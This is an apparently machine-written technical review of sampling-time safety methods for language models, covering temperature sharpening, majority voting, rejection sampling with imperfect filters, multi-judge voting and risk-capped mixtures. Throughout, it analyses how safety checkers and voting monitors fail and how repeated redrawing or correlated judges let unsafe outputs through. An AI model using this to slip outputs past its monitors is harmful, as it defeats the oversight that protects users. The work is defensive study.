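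Random sampling left the rate almost unchanged at high pollution, as the first theorem predicts. At low pollution, it cut the share of conversations with an unsafe response by 58%, from 0.90% to 0.38%. This may be because the theorem concerns the labels, while the experiment measures a system trained on them, and training can lose rare patterns that are still in the data. The counts are also small, since 0.90% of the 1,000 conversations in MultiWOZ's standard test set is nine, and 0.38% is about four. Whatever the reason, random labels alone account for much of the improvement at low pollution, where they lowered the rate of unsafe responses by 53%, compared with 69% for the largest-group version.

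A second test used only offensive replies from casual online conversations and counted how many became safe after rewriting. TEMP made 78% of them safe when 4% of its training data was unsafe, 62% when 10% was unsafe and 44% when 30% was unsafe. Replacements chosen at random made 52% safe, although that comparison may not use the same training mix. Raising the distance at which two replies count as similar from 0.22 to 0.42 lowered the share TEMP made safe from 78% to 30%, possibly because the larger groups mixed safe and unsafe replies.

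The safe replies were also bland. The paper prints seven rewritten replies to casual messages, and six of them begin with "I'm not sure". A sentence that fits almost any conversation is common in every context, so a rule that favours common replies will favour it.

### Lower temperature as a frequency weight

Lowering the temperature applies the same idea to a model's own probabilities. In the simplest version, a system raises the probability of each complete response to a power α above 1 and rescales the results to sum to 1. Researchers call this change sharpening and the resulting distribution a power distribution. A response y with original probability p(y) has weight p(y)^(α − 1), so with α = 2, a response that was originally twice as probable as another has twice its weight.

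Suppose a prompt has one safe and one unsafe response. If the unsafe response has a probability of 40%, squaring both probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 100% lowers it to 31%. If it has a probability of 60%, the same calculation raises it to 69%. The model's behaviour becomes more consistent in both cases, so consistency is a poor sign of safety.

Larsen's measurements illustrate the difference. Averaged over the four models, the share of prompts with mixed labels rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1, even though temperature 1 had the least compliance (3.0%). The most consistent model, Gemma 3 12B, also refused least often. Qwen 3 8B refused most often but changed its behaviour on more prompts than Gemma did. Gemma gave partial answers to 14.4% of the requests, compared with 6.5% for Qwen.

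Most other studies, including Broadwater's, find that a lower temperature is somewhat safer. In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026), attacks on most models succeeded more often as the temperature rose from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1, but some models changed much more than others. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The higher temperature always made models based on Llama more harmful on average but had no visible effect on those based on Mistral. One would expect this pattern if the most likely response is safe on most prompts, with the size of the effect depending on the model and the test.

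Howard and colleagues studied much higher temperatures, which developers use to get more varied text. They sampled replies at temperature 2 to prompts that seven models refuse at temperature zero. The models still refused 91.9% of the time on average. But when they sampled each prompt ten times, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal.

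Their remedy sharpens the distribution only where the most likely response is a refusal. The system starts to write the response it would give at temperature zero. If this is a refusal, the system returns it. Otherwise it discards the text and samples at the high temperature as usual. Refusals begin so uniformly that a few tokens are normally enough to rule one out, and the check adds 2% to 4% to the typical response time. The method raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. It gives no protection on harmful prompts that the model already answers at temperature zero, and it preserves mistaken refusals of harmless prompts.

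### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole responses

The temperature setting in ordinary software sharpens one token at a time, so it does not produce the power distribution. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that the two differ and calls equating them a common misconception. Which one is used can determine whether sharpening raises or lowers the risk of an unsafe output.

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of giving a single fixed refusal that begins with "Sorry", and a 10% chance of giving each of six dangerous recipes that begin with "Mix". Lowering the temperature from 1 to ½ squares the probabilities of the first token, giving 0.16 for "Sorry" and 0.36 for "Mix". After rescaling, the unsafe probability rises from 60% to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses instead gives 0.16 for the refusal and 0.01 for each recipe, or 0.06 for all six, so the unsafe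 probability falls to 27% after rescaling.

The token method treats "Mix" as one popular choice. The whole-response method takes into account that its popularity is divided among six continuations. In general, the power distribution gives a first token v a probability proportional to

p(v)^α × Σ p(rest | v)^α,

where the sum runs over every way of continuing after v. Temperature sampling uses only the p(v)^α part. The sum is 1 if the continuation is certain and smaller if it is unpredictable. In the example, it is 1 after "Sorry" and 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6 after "Mix". *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves the general result that whole-response sharpening favours beginnings whose continuations are more predictable. The gap can be very large. A later paper with the same main title as Karan and Du's, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), constructs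 a model that writes only two tokens and for which the two methods almost never return the same text.

Whole-response sharpening therefore works well for prompts where the safe response is a stock refusal and the harmful ones vary, but badly in the reverse case. For example, if a dangerous recipe had a probability of 40% and six different safe answers had 10% each, squaring the probabilities of whole responses would raise the risk from 40% to 73%, while lowering the temperature to ½ would cut it to 31%.

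This weighting also treats two recipes that differ by a comma as separate responses, so an answer that a model can phrase in many ways gets less weight than one it always phrases the same way. Short responses also get more weight, since each added token usually lowers a response's probability. Grouping responses by meaning, as TEMP tries to do, would avoid this but requires a good way to tell which responses mean the same thing.

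Sharpening whole responses also takes a lot of computing. Doing it exactly would require the probability of every possible response, so samplers approximate it by generating many candidates and keeping the more probable ones. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that these samplers do not sample the power distribution accurately with a realistic amount of computing. Even so, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) report in *Sharpen Without Search* that a sampler with sixteen candidates raised a model's score on 250 mathematics problems from 66.8% to 79.2%. They also trained a model to get most of this gain with a single response. A model's most probable answer to a mathematics problem is often right, but these results do not establish that its most probable answer to a harmful request is safe.

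### When the majority is unsafe

Every rule in this section makes common kinds of response more likely. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that TEMP does not work well when most responses are unsafe. Majority voting, in which a system draws several responses and returns the most common kind, has the same weakness.

Suppose a model either refuses a harmful request or unsafely complies. If it complies 30% of the time, a majority vote among three responses selects an unsafe response 21.6% of the time, and a vote among eleven does so 7.8% of the time. If it complies 60% of the time, the same votes raise the risk to 64.8% and 75.3%.

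Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two ways in which a vote between two answers can go wrong. Let B be 1 if the model's more common answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the chance that the sample happens to favour the less common answer. The chance of a wrong result is

B + (1 − 2B) × V

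The probability that the result is wrong is V if the common answer is right, and 1 − V if it is wrong. With n independent votes, each right with probability ρ, V is at most e^(−2n(ρ − ½)²), so it shrinks quickly as n grows. With 100 votes, the result is wrong less than 0.04% of the time if ρ = 0.7, and right less than 0.04% of the time if ρ = 0.3.

Such errors can last if developers train on the result of the vote. Test-time reinforcement learning has a model answer each new question many times and rewards the answers that agree with the majority. Khattar and colleagues mixed prompts designed to defeat safety training into a set of mathematics problems and applied the method with 64 votes per prompt. They tested five small models with three collections of such prompts. The rate of harmful responses to similar prompts fell in thirteen of the fifteen combinations of model and collection, stayed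 the same in one, and rose from 82% to 94% in the other, which involved a Qwen model.

A high starting rate of harmful responses did not always rise further. In another Qwen model it fell from 74% to zero, and in a Llama model it fell from 90% to 88%. Khattar and colleagues point out that the software compared only the last token of each response. Refusals with the same stock ending therefore counted as one answer, while harmful responses with different endings counted as separate answers. As a result, a refusal can be the most common answer even when most of the responses are harmful. An attacker can counter this effect by combining a harmful request with a mathematics problem in a single prompt, which made even a fairly safe model more harmful.

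Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on many individual questions. In *SafeLawBench* (2025), voting improved the average accuracy of 18 of 20 models on questions about safety, and all 18 scored above 49%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured the effect on each of 198 hard science problems, using 64 votes per problem. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9%, but accuracy fell on 56.6% of the problems. For Llama-3-8B, the average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, but accuracy fell on 65.7%. The averages rose because a few large gains outweighed many losses. This test measured correctness rather than safety, but a safety vote could just as easily lower the average risk while raising it on many prompts.

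In Bahuguna's data, trusting the vote only when agreement was high would not have been a reliable safeguard. On the problems with the highest agreement, the majority answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% of the time for Llama, which did better on problems with low agreement. This may be unavoidable without outside help because, as Wang and colleagues explain, a model that consistently gives one wrong answer produces the same pattern of votes as a model that consistently gives the right one. For safety, telling the two apart requires checking the content of the responses.

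## Rejecting candidates with an imperfect safety test

Rejection sampling checks what a response contains instead of how common it is. The system draws a response from the base distribution, tests it for safety, and returns it if it passes. Otherwise, the system draws again or abstains. Even a mediocre test makes the returned responses safer on most prompts, but repeated drawing can undo most of the protection on prompts where nearly every response is unsafe.

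### How a test changes the odds

With a perfect test, redrawing until something passes gives the safe-only distribution. Real tests make errors in both directions. For a given prompt, let t be the fraction of safe responses that the test accepts and f the fraction of unsafe ones, with common responses counting for more. A false acceptance is an unsafe response that passes, so f is the false acceptance rate. If the system redraws until something passes, each response's weight is its chance of passing. The mean weight is f for unsafe responses and t for safe ones, so the odds identity gives

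new odds = old odds × f / t

With t = 0.95 and f = 0.10, the odds of an unsafe response fall by a factor of 9.5, so the probability for the bank of ten responses falls from 30% to 4.3%. A test lowers the risk if f is below t and raises it if f is above t. A crude filter could easily raise it. For example, a filter that rejects every response containing the word "toxic" would probably block more warnings about mixing bleach and ammonia than recipes for doing so.

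The rule describes a system that never gives up. With a limit of N draws, the result also depends on how often anything passes. From here on, let s be the chance that a single draw passes:

s = p × f + (1 − p) × t

The system returns an unsafe response on draw k if the first k − 1 draws fail the test and draw k is an unsafe response that passes. This has probability (1 − s)^(k−1) × p × f. Summing from k = 1 to N gives

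unsafe probability = (p × f / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The fraction p × f / s is the unsafe share of the responses that pass, and it does not depend on N. The other factor is the chance that at least one response passes within N draws. The system abstains with the remaining probability, (1 − s)^N.

The table applies the formula to two prompts, again with t = 0.95 and f = 0.10. The model's responses are unsafe 5% of the time on the ordinary prompt and 99% of the time on the dangerous one.

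| Maximum draws | Ordinary prompt: unsafe response | Ordinary prompt: no response | Dangerous prompt: unsafe response | Dangerous prompt: safe response | Dangerous prompt: no response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50% | 9.3% | 9.9% | 0.95% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 0.55% | 0.9% | 18.7% | 1.8% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 0.55% | 0.08% | 26.6% | 2.6% | 70.9% |
| 10 | 0.55% | under 0.01% | 62.3% | 6.0% | 31.7% |
| No limit | 0.55% | 0% | 91.2% | 8.8% | 0% |

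On the ordinary prompt, the test cuts the risk of an unsafe response from 5% to about 0.55%, and a second draw eliminates most of the unanswered requests with almost no loss of safety. On the dangerous prompt, about 91% of the responses that pass are unsafe, however many draws are allowed. A system that draws once returns an unsafe response only 9.9% of the time because it usually returns nothing. Redrawing replaces those empty results with mostly unsafe responses.

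### Why the retry limit is a safety setting

Besides affecting cost and speed, the retry limit determines how much risk the system takes on its worst prompts. Suppose 99 of every 100 prompts are like the ordinary prompt and one is like the dangerous prompt. With a single draw, 0.59% of requests get an unsafe response and 10% get no response. With up to three draws, 0.81% get an unsafe response and 0.8% get none. With no limit, every request gets a response, but 1.46% of responses are unsafe, and the dangerous prompts account for more than 60% of those. Nearly all the gain in usefulness comes from the first two or three draws, but the risk keeps growing with further draws.

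The system usually cannot tell in advance whether a prompt is ordinary or dangerous, but repeated rejections are strong evidence. In this mixture, 0.7% of responses that pass on the first draw are unsafe. That share rises to 1.6% on the second draw, 10% on the third, 48% on the fourth and 83% on the fifth. Ordinary prompts almost never need a fifth draw, so a prompt that gets that far is probably dangerous.

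In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model took to produce an answer that an automatic checker passed, and human experts then regraded a sample of the passed answers. The experts judged 28% of the answers wrong for problems that took two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. Two language models that did the same regrading judged far fewer wrong, between 7% and 24% depending on the model and the group, so an audit by models alone would have understated the error rate.

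In the extreme case, a prompt has no safe responses, and the probability of an unsafe output is 1 − (1 − f)^N. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, for systems in which a checker approves actions proposed by a robot controller or language model. If f is 5%, the chance of approving an unsafe action is 40% after ten proposals and 92% after fifty. This assumes that the checker's errors on different proposals are independent. If it always erred on either all the proposals or none, the chance would stay at 5%. In the worst case, where it never erred on more than one proposal, the chance after ten would be 50%, the sum of the ten separate risks.

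To guard against this worst case, a developer who wants to keep the total risk below 5% with up to ten draws can use a test with a false acceptance rate of 0.5%. The bound then holds however the errors are related. Wan and colleagues prove more generally that a guarantee can hold under any change of model only if it limits the chance that the checker approves anything unsafe in the whole set of possible proposals. Limiting the error rate for each proposal separately is not enough.

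The system's behavior at the limit matters as much as the limit itself. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents that handled airline and retail requests under a safety verifier's supervision. An agent had three attempts at each step, after which the system accepted its last proposal by default so that the task could continue. The study counted any resulting violations as unsafe. On the dangerous prompt above, this default would raise the risk from 26.6% to 97.4%, almost the same as having no test.

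Sah and colleagues also found that after the verifier blocked an action, the agents completed the task in about 21% of cases at best, and almost never in the harder retail tasks. The agents saw the verifier's criticism before trying again, so their attempts were not the independent draws that the finite-N formula assumes. Such feedback can lead a model to a safe response, but also to an unsafe one that the test misses.

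### The ceiling on what resampling can achieve

Programmers met the same limit when using rejection sampling to get correct code from weak models. Many hoped that a cheap model with enough attempts could match an expensive one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that this fails when the tests are imperfect. They had models write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They filtered the programs with the tests supplied with each problem, and used a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct.

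However many programs a model writes, the chance of returning a correct one cannot exceed the share of correct programs among those that pass the test. For several of the weaker models, this limit was below the single-attempt success rate of GPT-4o, then a leading model, so they could not have matched it through resampling.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile when a faulty program does harm. They gave a correct program a value of 1, no program a value of 0, and a faulty program a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested, even if the attempts cost nothing. With a large enough penalty, the best limit was zero. The models solved the easy problems quickly, so later attempts went mostly to hard problems, where a program that passed the test was more likely to be faulty. The models are now obsolete, but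 the ceiling applies to any generator and any test that sometimes accepts a bad output.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula for success. With a as the chance that a draw is both correct and accepted, the probability of returning a correct answer is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

This is the finite-N formula above with correct answers in place of unsafe ones. Iyengar derives it for a system that draws all N answers at once and picks one at random from those that pass. Shuffling the answers and taking the first one that passes is equivalent, because every passing answer has the same chance of coming first. A system that draws one response at a time therefore carries the same risk as one that draws a batch. Ranking the accepted responses by helpfulness would give them different chances of being chosen and could change the risk.

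Both studies measure whether answers are correct, and a correct answer can be dangerous. Their formulas still apply to safety because they require only two classes of response and a test that accepts some of each, but their measured error rates do not carry over. Iyengar counts a missing answer as a failure, so additional draws can never reduce the probability of success. For safety, a missing answer is harmless, and each additional draw raises the chance of an unsafe response by the same factor as the chance of a safe one.

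### Error rates change with the model

A developer who relies on f has to measure it, and the measurement applies only to the model whose responses were tested. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that the supplied tests accepted 1.5% of the faulty programs by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that the accepted programs of weaker models were more often wrong. A strong model's faulty programs are more likely to pass, but it writes so few of them that they make up a smaller share of the programs that pass.

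For safety, this means that a better model could produce fewer unsafe responses, but those responses could be more convincing, so an old value of f would be too low. Some of this change may be easy to correct by resetting the test's threshold. Iyengar studied 19 tests that score mathematics answers and accept those above a threshold. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the tests accepted more wrong answers from the stronger of two models. When Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, only 9 tests accepted more wrong answers from the stronger model, about as many as expected by chance. A test that only passes or fails a response can't be corrected this way because it has no threshold to adjust.

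The measured value of f also depends on the examples used. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested the automatic checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task. They deliberately damaged finished work and counted how often the checks still accepted it. After they used these examples to repair the checks, the checks accepted none of 209 damaged versions, but they still accepted 23.3% of versions damaged in a new way. A safety filter that catches every known attack could likewise miss new ones, and there may be some unsafe responses that no test can detect.

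### Adding more checks

Since a single test leaves so much risk on the worst prompts, the obvious remedy is to use several. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, work out what this achieves under ideal conditions. Suppose that k checks all have the same error rates, that these rates do not depend on what the response says, and that the checks err independently. If the system returns only responses that pass all k checks, then

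new odds = old odds × (f / t)^k

On the dangerous prompt, a second check of the same quality would lower the unsafe share of accepted responses from 91% to 52%, and a third would lower it to 10%. But the average number of draws until a response passes, 1 / s, would rise from 9 with one check to 53 with two and 105 with three.

*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2024) builds a safety method on this idea. One language model writes a response and several copies of another vote on it. If enough of them disapprove, the first model writes new responses until one passes. Watts and Sokol claim that with a well-chosen number of voters and disapproval threshold, the failure rate falls exponentially as the operator spends more on checking.

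Watts and Sokol tested a customer service chatbot that had a secret password, using an attack prompt that sometimes made it give the password away. In a sample of 50 responses, 11 revealed something about the password. They had 50 checkers judge each response. The checkers approved safe responses 95% of the time and unsafe ones 18% of the time.

They made two forecasts from these data. The simpler one assumes that all unsafe responses are equally likely to be approved, and predicts that a failure rate of one in a trillion would take 41 times the compute of an unchecked response. The more cautious one uses a separate approval rate for each of the 50 responses, because those most likely to be approved will get through most often. It predicts that the same failure rate would take about 160 times the compute of an unchecked response.

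Watts and Sokol then ran the system with six voters, rejecting a response if at least four disapproved, until it had accepted 1,000 responses. Of these, 32 (3.2%) were unsafe, between the two forecasts of 2.2% and 4.2%. The agreement is partly luck, because the chatbot produced unsafe responses less often than in the sample. The system rejected 137 responses, only one of them wrongly, so 168 of the chatbot's 1,137 responses were unsafe, or about 15%, compared with 22% in the sample. The voters accepted 32 of those 168, or 19%, while the simpler forecast implies 8%. If the chatbot had produced unsafe responses as often as in the sample, about 5% of the accepted responses would have been unsafe.

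### When extra votes stop helping

The forecast of one in a trillion depends on how often the voters approve the most deceptive responses. Each vote is a fresh random draw from the same model, so the votes on one response can be independent, but each has the same chance of approving it. If that chance is 70% for a particular unsafe response, and a response needs half the votes to pass, then adding voters makes this one more likely to get through.

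The failure rate can approach zero only if some safe responses have a higher approval rate than every unsafe one. This is because, as the number of voters grows, responses with approval rates above the threshold almost always pass and those below it almost never do. Watts and Sokol state a weaker condition, that the checkers need only some randomness, so that they do not always agree. Eleven unsafe responses cannot establish that the stronger condition holds. If one unsafe response in a thousand had the same approval rate as a safe one, a sample of eleven would contain no such response 99% of the time, but the failure rate could not fall below about 1 in 3,500.

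*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves the kind of result that Watts and Sokol need. If the same answer is checked N times independently, the majority of the checks is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18), or 0.4% for 100 checks. The theorem assumes that a single check is reliably right more often than wrong on every possible answer, including the most deceptive one. It also does not cover drawing new answers, each of which gives the test another chance to fail.

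Iyengar gives the exact condition under which a majority vote makes things worse. Let T₁ and F₁ be the fractions of correct and wrong answers that one check accepts, and T_k and F_k the fractions that a majority of k checks accepts. With unlimited draws, the vote lowers the share of correct answers among those accepted exactly when

F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁

The vote does harm if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. The f / t rule applies here too, because the odds of a wrong answer depend only on the ratio F_k / T_k.

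In Iyengar's example, 40% of a model's answers are correct. Every check accepts the same 90% of the correct answers and rejects the other 10%. Of the wrong answers, 60% are convincing and pass a check 75% of the time, while the others pass 5% of the time. A single check accepts 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 47% of the wrong answers, so 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.6 × 0.47) = 56.1% of the answers it accepts are correct. With a very large number of checks, the majority accepts all the convincing wrong answers and none of the others, which is 60% of the wrong answers. It still accepts 90% of the correct answers, so the ceiling on the share of accepted answers that are correct drops to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.36) = 50%.

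A higher rate of false acceptance is not always harmful. If each check had a 60% chance of accepting any given correct answer, a majority vote over many checks would accept essentially all correct answers. The ceiling would then rise from 46% to 52.6%, even though the vote accepts more wrong answers than a single check does.

Both effects occur with real judges. Iyengar used eight language models' verdicts on answers to MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and GPQA (hard science questions), treating each check as a call to one of the eight at random. On MATH-500, a majority of nine calls accepted 53.4% of the wrong answers, compared with 50.7% for one call. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, although overall success hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success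 by up to 4.8 percentage points. Whether a safety vote would resemble the MATH-500 result or the GPQA result depends on how many unsafe responses are accepted by most of the judges.

Requiring every check to approve avoids the problem of convincing majorities, because an extra check can then only reduce the number of unsafe responses that pass. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove this for a model judge added to a fixed automatic check. However, the guarantee covers a single decision and may not hold if the system redraws. For example, an extra check might block half of the safe responses that would have passed but only a tenth of the unsafe ones. On the ordinary prompt, this check would lower the risk of a single draw from 0.50% to 0.45%. If the system redraws until something passes, the check would raise the risk from 0.55% to about 1%, because it increases f / t.

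### Different checkers with the same blind spots

Using several different models may not solve the problem, because they could all miss the same unsafe outputs. Software engineers had hoped that programs written by separate teams would catch each other's errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. The programmers had similar training and made similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

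Language models behave much the same way. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while equally accurate independent models would have been right 99.99% of the time. At this level of correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. This test also measures correctness rather than safety.

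Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safety checks on 560 actions by AI agents that ought to be blocked, such as deleting a production database. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action about 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. A set of 174 fixed text patterns missed 13.4% on its own. Combined with one of the judges, it missed 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected if their errors were independent.

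The difference is large enough to matter when the system redraws rejected responses. If the second check on the dangerous prompt missed half of the unsafe responses that the first one missed, roughly as Yang's two judges did, and still accepted 95% of the safe ones, about 85% of the responses the system returned would be unsafe. The share would be 52% with independent checks and 91% with a single check.

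Yang's fixed patterns probably help because they match text and do not depend on a model's judgement. But they missed 52.9% of the actions in a collection they were not designed for. An attacker who knew the patterns could also write an action that matched none of them, and the study did not include attackers who adapted to the checks.

A check's own error rate did not reliably predict how much it improved a combination of checks. Yang found that extra patterns for cloud services lowered the pattern set's miss rate by a fifth, counting actions sent for human review as misses, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. A much cruder list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions on its own but caught a few that groups of three judges had missed. The f / t rule remains exact for correlated checks if f and t are the acceptance rates of the whole combination, so developers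 need to measure the checks together.

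## Choosing weights under a limit on expected risk

A filter only passes or fails each response. Many systems have finer information, such as separate scores for each candidate's risk and helpfulness. A designer can then choose sampling probabilities that maximize average helpfulness while keeping the expected risk below a chosen limit. Standard software solves this problem exactly, but how much safety the solution provides depends on what the risk scores measure and how accurate they are.

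### The best mixture of fixed candidates

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh start from a fixed set of candidates that always includes a standard refusal. They measure every candidate against that refusal. The helpfulness gain M_i is candidate i's helpfulness score minus the refusal's, and the extra risk Δ_i is its risk score minus the refusal's, so the refusal itself has zero for both. Their method, Safety Game, chooses a probability π_i for each candidate to

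maximise Σ π_i M_i, subject to Σ π_i Δ_i ≤ T

The probabilities cannot be negative and must sum to 1. The cap T is the extra risk the operator accepts. The problem is a linear program, meaning that the goal and the limits are all weighted sums of the unknowns. If T is zero or more, always refusing satisfies the cap, so the program has a solution at least as helpful as refusing. The name comes from a game between the assistant and a user who may or may not misuse the answer.

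The base probabilities do not appear in the program. The implied weight of a candidate is π_i divided by its base probability, so a response the model almost never produces can become the most likely output.

Suppose the home-chemistry question has three candidates, the refusal has no risk, and each risk score is the estimated probability that the response is unsafe.

| Candidate | Helpfulness gain | Risk |
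|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0% |
| Baking-soda experiment | 6 | 2% |
| Detailed guide to a more vigorous reaction | 10 | 32% |

With a cap of 5%, the baking-soda experiment alone leaves 3 percentage points of risk unused. Replacing it entirely with the detailed guide would add 30 points, so the system can move 3/30, or 10%, of the probability to the guide. The best mixture is 90% baking soda and 10% guide, with an expected helpfulness of 6.4. If the system mixed the guide with the refusal instead, it could give the guide a probability of 5/32, or 15.6%, but the expected helpfulness would be only 1.6. With a cap of 1%, the best mixture is half refusal and half baking soda.

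The program never needs more than two candidates, however many there are. Suppose a mixture uses three. The system can shift probability among them while keeping the total probability and the expected risk constant, because that imposes only two conditions on three numbers. Helpfulness changes at a constant rate during such a shift, so at least one direction doesn't lower it. If the system shifts probability in that direction until one of the three probabilities reaches zero, the resulting mixture of two is at least as helpful.

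### What the cap allows

In this example, one user in ten gets the detailed guide, although its risk is more than six times the cap. A cap on expected risk would even allow a response that is certain to be unsafe to have a probability of up to 5%, if the other candidates had no risk.

If the risk scores are accurate probabilities, the probability of an unsafe response to the prompt is still at most 5%, as intended. A stricter rule would exclude every candidate with a risk above 5%. The best choice would then be the baking-soda experiment, with a helpfulness of 6 and a risk of 2%. The mixture is about 7% more helpful than that choice and has 2.5 times the risk.

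Even the cap on expected risk holds only if the system draws at random from the mixture. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh's algorithm instead returns the candidate with the highest probability. At a cap of 5%, it returns the baking-soda experiment, which is safer than the mixture. At a cap of 20%, the best mixture gives the guide a probability of 60%, so the algorithm would return it every time, at a risk of 32%.

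### Allowing for errors in the scores

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh's Theorem 3.1 covers imperfect risk scores. If every score is within ε of its true value, a mixture that keeps the estimated extra risk at or below T − 2ε also keeps the true extra risk at or below T. The factor of two arises because extra risk is the candidate's score minus the refusal's, and the candidate's score could be too low by ε while the refusal's is too high by ε.

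If errors can reach one percentage point, a system that must keep true expected risk within 5% should therefore set its cap at 3%. In the example, the lower cap reduces the guide's probability from 10% to 3.3%. If errors can reach three points, the cap would have to be −1%. No mixture of the three candidates, including the refusal alone, could meet that cap, so Safety Game would return the refusal by default.

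The error bound has to hold for every candidate, so one serious mistake can invalidate it even if the scorer is accurate on average. If the guide were certain to be unsafe but the scorer had estimated its risk at 32%, the mixture chosen under the 5% cap would have a true risk of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100% = 11.8%.

### Averaging logarithms instead of probabilities

The example measures risk as a probability, but Nguyen and Tran-Thanh's experiments use the logarithm of a probability. They ask a language model whether a response is harmful, then take the logarithm of the probability of "yes" as a share of the combined probability of "yes" and "no". When they use a separate safety classifier, they take the logarithm of its probability that the response is unsafe. The cap therefore limits the average log-risk, which can be low even when the average risk is high.

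Suppose the refusal has a risk of 0.01, and the average extra log-risk is capped at zero to keep the mixture no riskier than refusing. Two other candidates have risks of 0.5 and 0.0001, so their extra log-risks are log(0.5 / 0.01) = 3.9 and log(0.0001 / 0.01) = −4.6. An equal mixture of the two has an average extra log-risk of −0.35, which is within the cap, but its average risk is 0.25, which is 25 times that of the refusal.

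The problem gets worse if the safer candidate becomes even safer. If its risk fell to 0.00000001, the cap would allow the riskier candidate a probability of 78%, and the average risk could rise to 39%. This happens because the cap uses the logarithm of each risk. The logarithm of a tiny risk is a large negative number, which can offset a high probability of choosing a dangerous response. Theorem 3.1 remains true, but it limits only the average log-risk. Using the risks themselves in the cap, instead of their logarithms, would remove this flaw and leave the program just as easy to solve.

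### Results on SORRY-Bench

SORRY-Bench is a collection of requests that a model should refuse. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh used 440 of them, each with sixteen fixed responses that people had labelled as safe or unsafe. Of the 7,040 responses, 2,139 were unsafe, so picking one uniformly at random would give an unsafe response 30.4% of the time.

In one experiment, several selection rules used the same risk scores from the classifier Llama Guard 3. Another model rated the quality of the safe responses from 1, for a bare refusal, to 3, for a response that offers useful alternatives.

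| Selection rule | Safe selections out of 440 | Average probability on unsafe responses | Quality of safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk score | 436 | 15.7% | 1.99 |
| Most helpful response with a risk score of at most 0.5 | 284 | 18.0% | 2.02 |
| Most helpful response with a risk score of at most 0.1 | 392 | 10.9% | not reported |
| Safety Game, cap −10 | 436 | 0.9% | 1.98 |
| Safety Game, cap −2 | 419 | 15.5% | 2.11 |
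| Safety Game, cap 0 | 262 | 39.7% | 1.95 |

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh emphasise that Safety Game made 419 safe selections, compared with 338 for the best filter. However, their table lists 392 for that filter, which would cut the lead from 81 prompts to 27. The filter also put less probability on unsafe responses than Safety Game did. Choosing the response with the lowest risk score gave 436 safe selections, more than Safety Game at its preferred cap of −2. Safety Game's advantage at that cap is that its refusals are modestly better.

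The two safety measures also differ. Safety Game selected a safe response for 419 prompts and an unsafe one for the other 21, or 4.8%, but its mixtures put 15.5% of their probability on unsafe responses. Returning the most probable candidate instead of drawing one at random would explain the gap. A system that sampled from these mixtures would give unsafe responses about three times as often as the 4.8% rate. The lowest-score rule has a similar gap even though it should return a single response, so the probabilities in the table may not describe what that rule would do in use.

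The preference for a cap of −2 is a reason to doubt the risk scale. The refusal has an extra log-risk of zero, so a negative cap rules it out unless a safer candidate offsets it. At a cap of zero, which should mean no more risk than refusing, the mixtures put 39.7% of their probability on unsafe responses, more than weighting the candidates equally would. Averaging logarithms is a likely cause, as are errors by Llama Guard, which classed 903 of the 2,139 unsafe responses as safe. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh compared the caps on the same 440 prompts, so the experiment does not establish that −2 would work well on other prompts.

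In a robustness test, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the log-risk scores reduced the number of safe selections from 419 to 381, and a standard deviation of 5 reduced it to 336. Random noise is a mild test because real scoring errors can consistently favour a particular kind of unsafe response.

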